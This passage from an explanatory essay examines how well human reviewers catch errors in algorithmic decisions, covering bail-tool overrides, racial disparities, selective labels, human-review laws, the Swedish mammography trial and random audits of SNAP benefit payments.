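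The comparison requires an estimate of how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The court assigned judges by a rota, so each judge saw a similar mix of people, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of that judge's released defendants who got into trouble, then extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone. If the analysis ignored how judges were assigned, the data were compatible with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

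Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. For 69% of judges, the results were worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random.

These estimates combine overrides in both directions, but other figures in the paper give some idea of each direction. Of all released defendants, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. The rate was 14.8 percentage points higher among those whom judges released despite a "detain" recommendation than among those they released in line with a "release" recommendation. Together, these figures imply rates of about 29% and 14%, respectively.

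About seven in ten of the people whom judges freed against the tool's advice caused no recorded trouble. Each could count as a corrected false positive, but the figure doesn't show that the judges chose well, since a judge who freed flagged defendants at random might have been right about as often. Still, if anything like that share of all "detain" recommendations is wrong, a judge's scrutiny is more useful for those than for "release" recommendations.

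The judges' overrides of "release" recommendations look worse. The researchers estimate that if judges had freed everyone recommended for release, 13.8% would have missed court or been arrested. The rate among those whom judges actually freed was almost the same, about 14%. It should have been noticeably lower if judges had been detaining the riskiest people in this group. The comparison is rough, because the 13.8% estimate could be off by a point or two, but it gives no sign that these overrides caught the tool's false negatives.

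The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm but overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, so a court couldn't identify its best judges from their override rates. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after another defendant in one of their cases was arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, the more accurate judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay.

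Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the more accurate judges, but years of experience, political party and a law degree made no clear difference.

It may be right to override other tools more often. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial of a risk tool in court, which involved 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the tool's recommendations followed 70% of them, but made about as many errors of each kind as judges who did not see them. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed the same trial and found that the tool on its own would have produced more false positives (unneeded cash bail) than the judges did, so judges who followed it more closely would have been harsher without being more accurate.

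Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also discuss research by Kleinberg and colleagues that may help explain the differences by charge in New York. Judges in that research tended to treat low-risk defendants as high-risk when the current charge was serious, and to release high-risk defendants when it was minor. If New York's judges did the same, they would have overridden too many release recommendations in felony cases, and perhaps too few in misdemeanour cases.

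### Overrides by race

New York's tool recommended release at nearly identical rates for people of different races charged with violent felonies, but judges did not follow those recommendations equally.

| Violent-felony cases | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release | 78% | 78% | 77% |
| Judges followed that recommendation | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| Judges set bail or ordered detention despite it | 44% | 39% | 29% |

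The Data Collaborative for Justice links the racial difference to judges' tendency to overrate some risk factors that are correlated with race. Judges were less likely to follow a release recommendation when the defendant had earlier convictions or warrants or lacked stable housing. The tool had already taken criminal history and housing into account, so a judge who held them against the defendant again was counting them twice. This could produce a racial difference even if the judge never considered race. Violent felonies also vary in seriousness, which may account for some of the difference.

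Judges in Kentucky showed a similar pattern after the state introduced bail recommendations, according to a 2019 paper by the economist Alex Albright that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. They were more likely to override low and moderate risk ratings for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often, so white defendants benefited more from them.

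Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells (2023), in *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models*, studied 1,990 defendants in Prince William County, Virginia. The tool used there recommended detaining 13% of them, and the court detained 52%. Even if the court detained everyone the tool recommended detaining, it must also have detained at least 50% of the Black defendants and 41% of the white defendants whom the tool had recommended for release.

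The researchers estimate that the court wrongly detained 51.4% of Black defendants and 39.7% of white ones. These figures are much less certain than the counts, because they had no record of who missed court or reoffended. Their statistical model treats the tool's recommendation and the judge's decision as two imperfect measurements of whether each defendant would have missed court or reoffended. When the two disagree, the model's estimate of which one was wrong depends heavily on its assumptions.

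Overrides don't always widen racial differences. Angelova and colleagues compared white defendants with Black, Hispanic and other non-white defendants who posed the same risk. They estimate that about a third of judges released the two groups at more equal rates than the algorithm would have. More accurate judges also tended to be fairer by this measure. In Allegheny County, investigations of calls that warranted the "mandatory" label became more common for both Black and white children after the tool arrived, with a slightly larger rise for white children. But Anwar and colleagues found that racial differences in detention shrank as judges followed recommendations more often.

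### Recommendations as cover

Kentucky provides a good test of whether recommendations affect judges at all, given how often judges override them. Its judges could see a defendant's risk level before they received any advice about what to do with it. A checklist gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points, and court staff told the judge whether the total was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation that judges not require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk, who made up 90% of cases, while the checklist stayed the same.

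Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared about 131,000 bail decisions from before and after the change. Decisions without money bail, which she calls lenient, rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, for low- and moderate-risk defendants. They did not rise similarly for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored, so part of the rise might have come from new information. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other 20%, she concludes that the recommendation itself raised lenient bail by 30% to 40% in cases with scores near the boundary between moderate and high. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whose low risk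 was obvious without a label.

Albright's explanation fits the blame model of McLaughlin and Spiess. The recommendation protected judges from blame, because they could point to state policy if a released defendant committed a crime. Going against a recommendation can also increase blame. Albright describes a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. The calls came partly because the low bail had gone against a risk assessment.

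The Kentucky data show that the recommendation did more than inform judges about risk, but they don't separate the effect of blame from two other possible explanations. Judges who departed from the recommendation had to give a reason, though a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. Some judges may also have followed it because they thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy. All three explanations predict more lenient decisions.

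The rise in lenient bail also doesn't show whether judges were checking the recommendations better or worse. A release recommendation gives judges cover whether it is right or wrong, so it should lead them to correct fewer false negatives as well as to release more people who pose little risk. Kentucky's judges still overrode many recommendations, requiring money bail in more than half of the cases where the state advised against it.

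The US immigration service did roughly the reverse of the Kentucky experiment. Its risk tool could recommend that officers detain an immigrant, release them or refer the case to a supervisor, but in June 2017 the agency removed the "release" option. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* reports the government's explanation that the change brought the tool into line with a presidential order to end "catch and release".

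Officers could still release people, but Hausman reports in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* that releases fell suddenly from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. When officers ordered a release against the tool's recommendation, supervisors became more likely to overrule them. This second review therefore made false positives harder to correct.

Hausman's result is consistent with officers having relied on the tool to protect themselves from blame, but it is weaker evidence than the Kentucky result. Albright points out that the tool's risk predictions changed at the same time as its recommendations, so the two effects can't be separated. Officers and supervisors may also have understood the removal of "release" as an instruction about what their superiors wanted.

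Overrides can also change the tool. *The Human Factor*, a study of the same immigration system, compares how often officers disagreed with low-risk and high-risk ratings. Larger gaps between the two rates led to more punitive scoring in later versions of the tool. An agency that updates its tool this way treats officers' overrides as corrections, though nobody has checked whether the original ratings were wrong. Officers would then have less reason to override the new version, so its override rate could fall even if it were no more accurate.

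## Cases that no person reviews

In the court, hotline and immigration records, an official decided every case. Many organisations instead use a score or a rule to choose which cases a person sees. If only flagged cases go to a reviewer, the catch rate for false negatives is zero. Training, warnings and clearer displays can't raise it, because they affect only the cases the reviewer sees.

### How cases reach a reviewer

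A benefits agency might use software to score each claim for possible fraud, based on the income and household details the claimant reports. If the score is above a threshold, an investigator takes over and may ask for bank statements, contact an employer or interview the claimant. The investigator then clears the claimant or demands repayment. The agency pays every other claim as submitted. A wrongly flagged claimant may wait weeks for money, but the investigator has a chance to notice the mistake. The agency discovers a fraudulent claim below the threshold only if somebody reports it or the agency happens to check it for another reason.

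The threshold often depends on staffing. If investigators can handle 400 claims a month, the agency has little use for a threshold that flags 1,000. The agency's budget then determines how many false negatives go unreviewed, and the investigators have no control over that number.

US health insurers often require approval before they will pay for a treatment, a process called prior authorisation. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) describe software that their company, Anterior, makes for this process. The software compares a patient's records with the insurer's criteria for the treatment. It recommends approval or escalates the request to a person, and never recommends denial. A nurse who reviews the request can approve it or send it on for further review.

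Here, the software flags a request by escalating it to a nurse. A false positive is an escalated request that met the criteria, and the nurse can still approve it after a delay. A false negative is a request that the software approved although it did not meet the criteria. If the insurer lets approvals take effect automatically, no person reviews that request. The insurer bears most of the cost of wrong approvals, which is a good reason to let patients have quick approvals, although an unnecessary operation can also harm the patient. A nurse who sees only escalated requests also knows that the software declined to approve them, which may make refusing them seem safer.

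Selvaraj and colleagues tested the software on 7,166 requests covered by 27 sets of criteria. Nurses had reviewed every request, so the researchers could treat the nurses' decisions as correct and count both wrong approvals and unnecessary escalations. An insurer that stopped sending approvals to nurses could no longer count the wrong ones. The paper's main measure adds both kinds of error together, so it can't show which kind the software makes more often.

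On a large social media platform, software typically scores each new post. It removes posts with very high scores, puts doubtful ones in a queue for a moderator and leaves the rest up. A person reviews any other post only if its author complains about the removal or another user reports it. The author of a removed post usually notices and has a reason to complain, but someone harmed by a post that stays up may never see it. For example, if members of a private group share a false rumour about a neighbour, the neighbour may not see it, and members who enjoy it may not report it. Reports therefore uncover some of the software's misses, mainly those that annoy the people who see them.

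### What selective labels hide

An organisation that checks only flagged cases also does not collect the data it would need to count the errors it misses. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims, half from wage earners and half from self-employed people, and 200 claims in each group contain a serious error. The software detects errors in wages well but errors in business income poorly. It flags 400 claims, and the agency investigates only those.

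| | Claims | Claims with errors | Flagged | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage earners | 5,000 | 200 | 300 | 150 | 50 |
| Self-employed | 5,000 | 200 | 100 | 10 | 190 |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 400 | 160 | 240 |

The software misses 240 of the 400 errors, so its false negative rate is 60%. The agency can't calculate this, because it has no information for the last column. It knows that 160 of the 400 claims the software flagged had errors, but it doesn't know how many of the other 9,600 did. The number could be anywhere from zero to 9,600, so the false negative rate could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The agency should leave that entry in its report blank.

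The gap grows if the agency retrains the software on its own records and counts every uninvestigated claim as correct. Wage earners then appear to make errors in 3% of claims and self-employed people in 0.2%, although the true figure is 4% for both. The new version will flag more wage earners and fewer self-employed people, so investigators will find even fewer errors among the self-employed, and the next round of records will understate their error rate further. Training only on the investigated claims doesn't solve the problem, because half of the flagged wage earners had made an error, compared with one in ten of the flagged self-employed people.

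Whether false positives or false negatives stay hidden depends on which decision reveals the outcome. A fraud agency investigates the cases that are flagged, so it learns about its false positives but not its false negatives. In bail decisions, courts can observe only how released defendants behave, so the false positives, people who were detained unnecessarily, stay hidden. Lenders likewise never learn which of the applicants they refused would have repaid.

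Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes can mislead regulators. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but a provider could meet that requirement on paper with figures that leave out everyone whose outcome is unknown. The researchers show that, for certain measures of accuracy and fairness, a regulator can sometimes establish that another algorithm would be more accurate for two groups of people and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. This could show that a tool needs replacing, but it doesn't show how many cases the tool missed.

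Statisticians often try to fill such gaps by giving extra weight to the few investigated cases that resemble the uninvestigated ones. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) explain in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* why this can fail at a child-abuse hotline. The method works only if every kind of call has some chance of being investigated. If workers always close a certain kind of call without investigating, there are no investigated examples to weight.

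De-Arteaga and colleagues propose training the software on workers' decisions where the workers seem to agree with one another, and on recorded outcomes elsewhere. In their data, this made the software more precise on cases that workers treated as high-risk but whose risk the recorded outcome did not fully capture. But the method depends on the workers being right, and they acknowledge that consistent workers may share a mistaken belief or a bias, which can't be detected from the data alone. If workers wrongly close every call of one kind, software trained on those decisions will repeat the mistake.

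### Which errors the law sends to a person

Several laws require a person to take part in automated decisions, but most of them apply only when the decision goes against someone.

| Rule | When a person must take part | Errors that person can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22, General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | When a decision would otherwise be fully automated and has legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions | Mainly harsh errors, because those are the ones people contest |
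| Article 14(5), EU AI Act | When a remote biometric system identifies someone | False matches |
| Article 20, EU Digital Services Act | When someone complains about a platform's decision to remove content or leave it up | Wrongful removals, and harmful content left up after a report |
| California's SB 1120 and similar US state laws | When an insurer would refuse care as medically unnecessary | Wrongful refusals |

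Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by other laws or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Claimants have good reason to do so when software wrongly flags them for fraud, but not when it wrongly clears them. These rights belong to the person the decision is about, so if a bank's software misses a fraud, the victim can't use Article 22 to demand that someone review the fraudster's case.

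The word "solely" also leaves a loophole, since an organisation could add a person who approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A fraud score that largely determines who loses benefits might be treated the same way.

The European Commission has proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported that a draft by EU governments appeared to drop those changes. The governments agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The existing Article 22 remains in force, as the governments must now negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize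 negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

The AI Act's two-person check is designed to protect people against false matches. The recital explaining it, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, refers to the "significant consequences for persons in the case of an incorrect match". The two people may work for different organisations, and one may be the system's operator. The check applies to systems that search for a person among many, not to passport gates.

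This requirement will apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the postponement to 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline.

The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, covers both kinds of error. An author whose post a platform removes can complain free of charge for at least six months, and so can a user who reported a post that the platform left up. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms can't leave those decisions entirely to software. But the right to complain about a post that stays up depends on a report, so if nobody reports a harmful post, as in the private group, the Act gives no one a reason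 to review it. Small platforms are also exempt from the complaint rules.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from using software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician has to make that judgment. Texas and Arizona passed similar laws in 2025. Anterior's software fits such rules well because it can only approve or escalate. The laws protect patients from refusals that no clinician has considered, but a review lasting only a few seconds may not protect them much. The laws also let insurers automate approvals without checking any of them.

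There is a good reason for this imbalance. A person who loses benefits, treatment or liberty is entitled to an explanation from someone who can reverse the decision, but it is hard to give a similar right to people who don't know that a system has missed something. Organisations can't expect complaints about most false negatives, so they have to look for these errors themselves.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

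Green argues that laws like these can do harm. His survey suggests that people can't reliably correct algorithms. If so, a law that allows a flawed tool on condition that a person oversees it makes the tool look safe without making it safer, and officials and the public stop asking whether the agency should use it at all.

One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The court worried about the tool's errors and biases but allowed judges to consult the scores as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that such a tool is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, it raises the concerns the court meant to avoid.

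He also argues that oversight rules shift blame downwards. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false face match, the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", though he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective was responsible for checking the match, but more senior people had decided to use a system that produced so many false matches.

Green proposes that agencies justify their tools in writing instead of relying on case-by-case oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would have to show that its tool suits the decision and provide evidence that any human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the tool without democratic approval.

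Defenders of oversight rules can reply that the rules need better evidence and that such evidence is achievable. Green calls the possible improvement in oversight an open empirical question, although he doubts that training and design can fully solve the problem. Results since his survey are mixed, but some are encouraging. Second readers in breast screening overturned about half of the incorrect flags and few of the correct ones, and law students with an AI assistant made fewer errors of both kinds.

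*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check whether oversight works, from simple checklists to full experiments. A checklist takes little effort, but a company could complete it without knowing whether its reviewers catch any errors. An experiment comes much closer to providing the evidence that Green demands. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards supporting the AI Act should refer to current research on automation bias. There is still time to do this. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies had by then published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

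The reply works better for cases that reach a reviewer than for those that don't. Even an excellent test of investigators would miss the 240 errors in the benefits example that no investigator saw. Green's approach could address these if the public review required an estimate of how many errors there are among unreviewed cases. His approach would also take time, and officials working without the tool make mistakes too, so delaying a good tool does some harm. A sensible compromise would be to let an agency run a limited trial of the whole workflow, including the cases that get less attention, before it decides whether to adopt the tool.

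### The Swedish screening trial

The Swedish MASAI trial, which tested a whole workflow in this way, provides the best evidence that deliberately unequal review can be right. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups and excluded 19 from the analysis. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI first gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

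About nine in ten scans went to a single reader, so screening 100 women took roughly 110 readings instead of 200. The trial reported a 44% reduction in reading work.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 81% | 74% |

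The detection rates come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field, and the other figures from RACGP's *AI-supported breast screening improves cancer detection*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines interval cancers as those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. Doctors find these cancers whatever score the AI gave, so they can reveal misses. They are an imperfect measure because some interval cancers grow after the scan, and some missed cancers stay undetected until the next screening.

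The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, or roughly 82 cancers against 93, with about 53,000 women in each group. This difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to almost a fifth more. The trial aimed to rule out a large increase, and it did. The AI group also had 16% fewer invasive interval cancers, 21% fewer large ones and 27% fewer of an aggressive type.

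The rise from 74% to 81% is statistically significant but harder to interpret. The AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers might otherwise have appeared at a later screening, or might never have caused harm. Finding a harmless cancer raises the share found at screening without reducing the number of missed cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers most of the extra detections useful, because they were mainly small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

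These results are for the whole workflow, so a gain among the scans with two readers could hide an increase in missed cancers among the low-scoring scans, which had only one. In a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the version of the software used in Sweden gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. Under the Swedish rule, the other 13% would have had only one reader, who might have overlooked some of them. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5%.

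The same software gave its top score to only 45% of the interval cancers, and the newer version did no better. More than half of these cancers, which screening had missed, would therefore have gone to a single reader. But the two readers Norway normally uses had not caught them either, so removing one might make little difference.

Denmark also found more cancers and had about a third fewer false positives after it introduced AI, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That result did not come from a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed.

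Two features of the Swedish trial limit how far other organisations can rely on it. A radiologist still looked at every woman's scan, whereas an unflagged benefit claim may get no human review. The researchers also followed up women with low scores as well as those with high scores. An agency that stopped reviewing low-risk claims and collected no outcomes for them could not tell whether its decision had worked.

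### Auditing cases at random

An agency can get similar information by checking some unflagged cases at random. Suppose the agency in the earlier example investigates 400 of its 9,600 unflagged claims. It should find about ten errors, which implies that the software missed about 240 in all. An estimate based on ten errors is rough, but the false negative rate would probably lie between 42% and 73%. Without these checks, it could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. About eight of the ten errors would be in claims from self-employed people, which would show the agency where its software is weak and give it better data for retraining.

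The same number of investigations found 160 errors among the flagged claims, so random checks are a poor way to find errors when time is short. They are useful for measuring what the software misses. An agency can make them more efficient by choosing claims with middling scores more often, as long as every claim has a known, nonzero chance of selection and the agency adjusts its estimate for the unequal chances.

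*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* describes how states check payments in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. Each month, every state draws a random sample of households that receive benefits. Auditors re-examine the households' files, interview them again and gather new information. They can therefore find errors that no software or caseworker suspected, including payments that were too low. The sample does not include people whom the state wrongly turned away, so states check refusals separately.

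These audits now matter more to states because, from October 2027, any state with a payment error rate of 6% or more must pay at least 5% of its benefit costs. Some states may owe hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Many states therefore want a second staff member to check applications before the first payment, but they can't afford to check every application.

The paper, published in November 2026, simulates three ways to choose what to check. In the first, an AI reads each file and flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a payslip. In the second, a statistical model ranks cases by their risk of error, and staff search the riskiest ones without being told where to look. In the third, which combines the two, staff check all the AI's flags and then search unflagged cases, starting with the riskiest.

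The AI can't flag income that an applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file indicates it. The risk model can still rank such a case highly if similar households have had errors before. It was trained on the random audits, which include errors that no one had flagged, so it avoids the selective labels problem.

The simulation assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that staff correct 80% of the real errors they check. Without a flag, staff take twice as long to search one part of a file and correct its errors only half the time. Suppose there are 100 errors, each in a different case, and the AI can detect 70 of them. If staff check only the flags, they correct about 45. The AI doesn't flag 14 of the errors it can detect or the 30 it can't. If staff also searched those 44 cases, they would correct about 22 more errors.

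In the simulation, 27 of the 49 jurisdictions began with an error rate of 6% or more. The table shows how many each approach brought below 6%.

| What staff check | Main assumptions | AI detects fewer kinds of error | AI also detects unreported income |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags only | 19 | 14 | 27 |
| High-risk cases, without AI flags | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| AI flags, then high-risk unflagged cases | 26 | 25 | 27 |

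Checking only the AI's flags works well if the AI can detect nearly all errors. If it can't, errors remain after staff have checked every flag, and extra staff time doesn't reduce them. In Massachusetts, staff reach that point while the error rate is still above 6%. In California, checking the flags alone brings the rate below 6%, and ranking cases by risk takes about ten times as much staff time to do the same. Where both the risk-ranked and combined approaches reach the target, the risk-ranked one typically takes about seven times as much staff time. Staff therefore have time to search for the AI's misses partly because the AI saves so much time on the errors it flags.

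These results depend on assumed error rates, since nobody has yet tested such an AI on real SNAP files. The simulation also uses hindsight to select the most effective parts of each file to check. Its data leave out households that were not entitled to any benefits, which makes the 6% target easier to reach. It does not measure the delays that false flags would cause for applicants, or whether states would wrongly refuse fewer people.

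The combined approach still leaves one group of errors that nobody looks for. Once a case is flagged, staff check only the flagged problem. If a household has a mistyped wage and an undeclared second job, and only the wage is flagged, staff would correct the wage and miss the job. This is one reason Washington, D.C., stayed above 6% under the combined approach, the only jurisdiction to do so. It needed to remove 57% of its errors by value and removed 55%.

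Random audits also burden people whom nobody suspects, who may have to find documents and attend an interview. Such audits are even harder to use where the hidden errors are false positives. To learn how many detained defendants would have returned to court, a court would have to release some of them at random, which few judges would accept. Researchers have to rely instead on differences between strict and lenient judges.

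## Effects on different groups of people

In the benefits example, the software missed 25% of the errors in wage earners' claims and 95% of those in self-employed people's claims. Tests of whether a system is fair usually compare error rates like these in its raw output. But where a person reviews the output, the errors that affect people are the ones that remain after review. If reviewers never change a correct output, then:

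- error rate after review = the system's error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a system flags 20% of the people in group A who don't warrant a flag and misses 10% of those who do. In group B, these rates are 10% and 20%. Reviewers catch 60% of the false positives and 10% of the false negatives in each group.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives before review | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
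| False positives after review | 8% | 4% | 4 points |
| False negatives before review | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| False negatives after review | 9% | 18% | 9 points |

Review removes more than half of the gap between the groups in false positives, but almost none of the gap in false negatives. If half of the people in each group warrant a flag, the system is initially wrong about 15% of each group. After review, 8.5% of group A and 11% of group B still have wrong results, although no reviewer treated anyone differently because of their group. Group A gained more because most of its errors were false positives, which these reviewers catch more often than false negatives.

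Now suppose reviewers catch only 30% of group A's false positives but 60% of group B's. Review lowers group A's false positive rate from 20% to 14% and group B's from 10% to 4%. The gap is still 10 points, but group A's rate has gone from twice group B's to 3.5 times. Both rates have fallen, so an agency that looked only at the total would see an improvement.

The same reviewers could also make an even-handed system unfair. If the system wrongly flagged 10% of each group, 7% of group A and 4% of group B would still be wrongly flagged after review. Other reviewers could remove an existing disparity. If they caught 70% of group A's false positives and 40% of group B's, the original rates of 20% and 10% would both fall to 6%. An audit of the model alone therefore can't establish whether outcomes are fair.

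Reviewers also turn some correct outputs into errors. Let s be the system's false positive rate, c the catch rate and w the share of correct clearances that reviewers wrongly change to flags. Then:

- false positive rate after review = s(1 − c) + (1 − s)w

In the first example, suppose reviewers also wrongly flag 5% of group A's correct clearances and 1% of group B's. The false positive rates rise to 12% and 4.9%, so the gap is about 7 points instead of 4. Judges in New York may have widened a gap this way, since they rejected release recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants.

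*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) uses a mathematical model to show that making a tool fairer when judged on its own can make the final decisions less fair. Suppose an employer believes that women score 10 points lower than men on a maths test, when in fact they score the same. A tool that ignores gender reports that applicants of a certain age and education average 60. The employer may raise or lower both estimates, but has no reason to change the 10-point difference between them. If the tool instead reports separate averages for men and women, and the employer gives those averages half the weight, the difference falls to 5 points.

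In a laboratory experiment, Gillis and colleagues asked people to estimate test-takers' maths scores from their age, gender and education and the average score of similar test-takers. When that average combined men and women, participants rated women lower overall, although women had done better. When it was separate for each gender, there was no clear difference. Participants misjudged how education relates to maths performance for each gender rather than simply marking women down, since they rated women and men with similar profiles much alike. The researchers call these results preliminary. Nobody in the experiment was checking for errors, so it supports the point about audits but does not measure how often people catch errors.

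A reviewer can have different catch rates for different groups without being prejudiced. The ideal reviewer from the signal detection example has a d′ of 2 and considers both errors equally bad. If 36% of one group's flags are right, this reviewer corrects 90% of the false ones. If 70% of another group's flags are right, the reviewer needs less evidence to accept a flag and corrects only 72% of the false ones. This policy produces the fewest errors overall, but it makes a wrongly flagged person in the second group less likely to be cleared, only because a larger share of the others flagged in that group were flagged correctly. A reviewer who used race or sex this way would often be breaking discrimination law.

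To find out whether people apply different standards to different groups, an organisation has to test those people as well as the model. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Facebook used signal detection theory to estimate how much evidence human labellers required before applying a label, and compared the results across groups. The method needs many cases with known answers. If an agency had 50 false positives from each of two groups, and reviewers caught 60% in one group and 45% in the other, the difference could easily be due to chance. With 400 from each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

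### Risk scores and race

Ben Green, the critic of oversight rules, and the computer scientist Yiling Chen have run several online experiments on whether people use risk scores differently for Black and white defendants. For *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), they asked 554 people in the US in 2018 to predict how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested again if released. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants, which included their race. About half also saw a risk score from a tool the researchers had built without using race or gender. The courts had released all the defendants, so the researchers knew what each had gone on to do.

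The score's influence is a measure of how far it moved people's predictions. Suppose a defendant's score is 50%, and participants who don't see it put the risk at 30% on average, while participants who see it put the risk at 42%. The score has moved predictions by 12 of the 20 points between 30% and 50%, so its influence is 0.6. An influence of 0 means that people ignored the score, and 1 means that they copied it.

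When the score was lower than the unaided prediction, its influence was about 0.6 for both races. When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Participants who saw the score were therefore more willing to raise their risk estimates for Black defendants than for white defendants, but about equally willing to lower them.

The paper describes this as a 25.9% stronger influence, which is the ratio of 0.68 to 0.54. The difference in predicted risk is small. Higher scores raised predictions by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, and chance could explain that gap. The influence measure also covers both correct and incorrect scores, so it doesn't show how often participants caught errors. It suggests that they would correct fewer overestimates for Black defendants only if they treated incorrect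 scores much like correct ones. They may well have done so, since their opinions of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on the cases they saw.

Green and Chen also looked at how often participants departed from the score in each direction.

| Participant's prediction | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the score | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Same as the score | 40.8% | 40.8% |
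| Lower than the score | 29.2% | 37.2% |

Once the researchers accounted for age, type of charge and criminal record, a defendant's race had no clear link with these departures. Participants raised their predictions for people with earlier arrests and convictions, which the tool had already counted, and Black defendants had more of both. The participants, like the New York judges, may have counted the same facts twice. But race did matter in the separate analysis of influence, so double counting may not fully explain the results.

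Participants who saw the score wrongly rated 18.3% of Black defendants as likely to get into trouble, compared with 9.0% of white defendants. The tool and the unaided participants also made more false positives for Black defendants, so this difference is not good evidence of unequal scrutiny. Seeing the score moved participants' false positive rate about 39% of the way from the unaided rate to the tool's rate for both races.

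*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) describes a larger experiment that tested whether presenting the score differently would help. In it, 1,156 people made predictions about bail. One group saw no score and another saw only the score. A third group had the score already filled in as their answer, a fourth saw an explanation of what had raised or lowered it, and a fifth learned after each prediction what the defendant had done. The last group predicted once before seeing the score and again afterwards.

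The researchers presented the score in five ways. Each raised predictions more for Black defendants than for white ones, although the difference was statistically significant in only three. With the plain score, the influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white ones, a gap of 0.38, which was much larger than in the earlier experiment. The gap was as large when the researchers revealed outcomes. Asking people to predict before they saw the score reduced the gap to 0.07, and this group also made the most accurate predictions.

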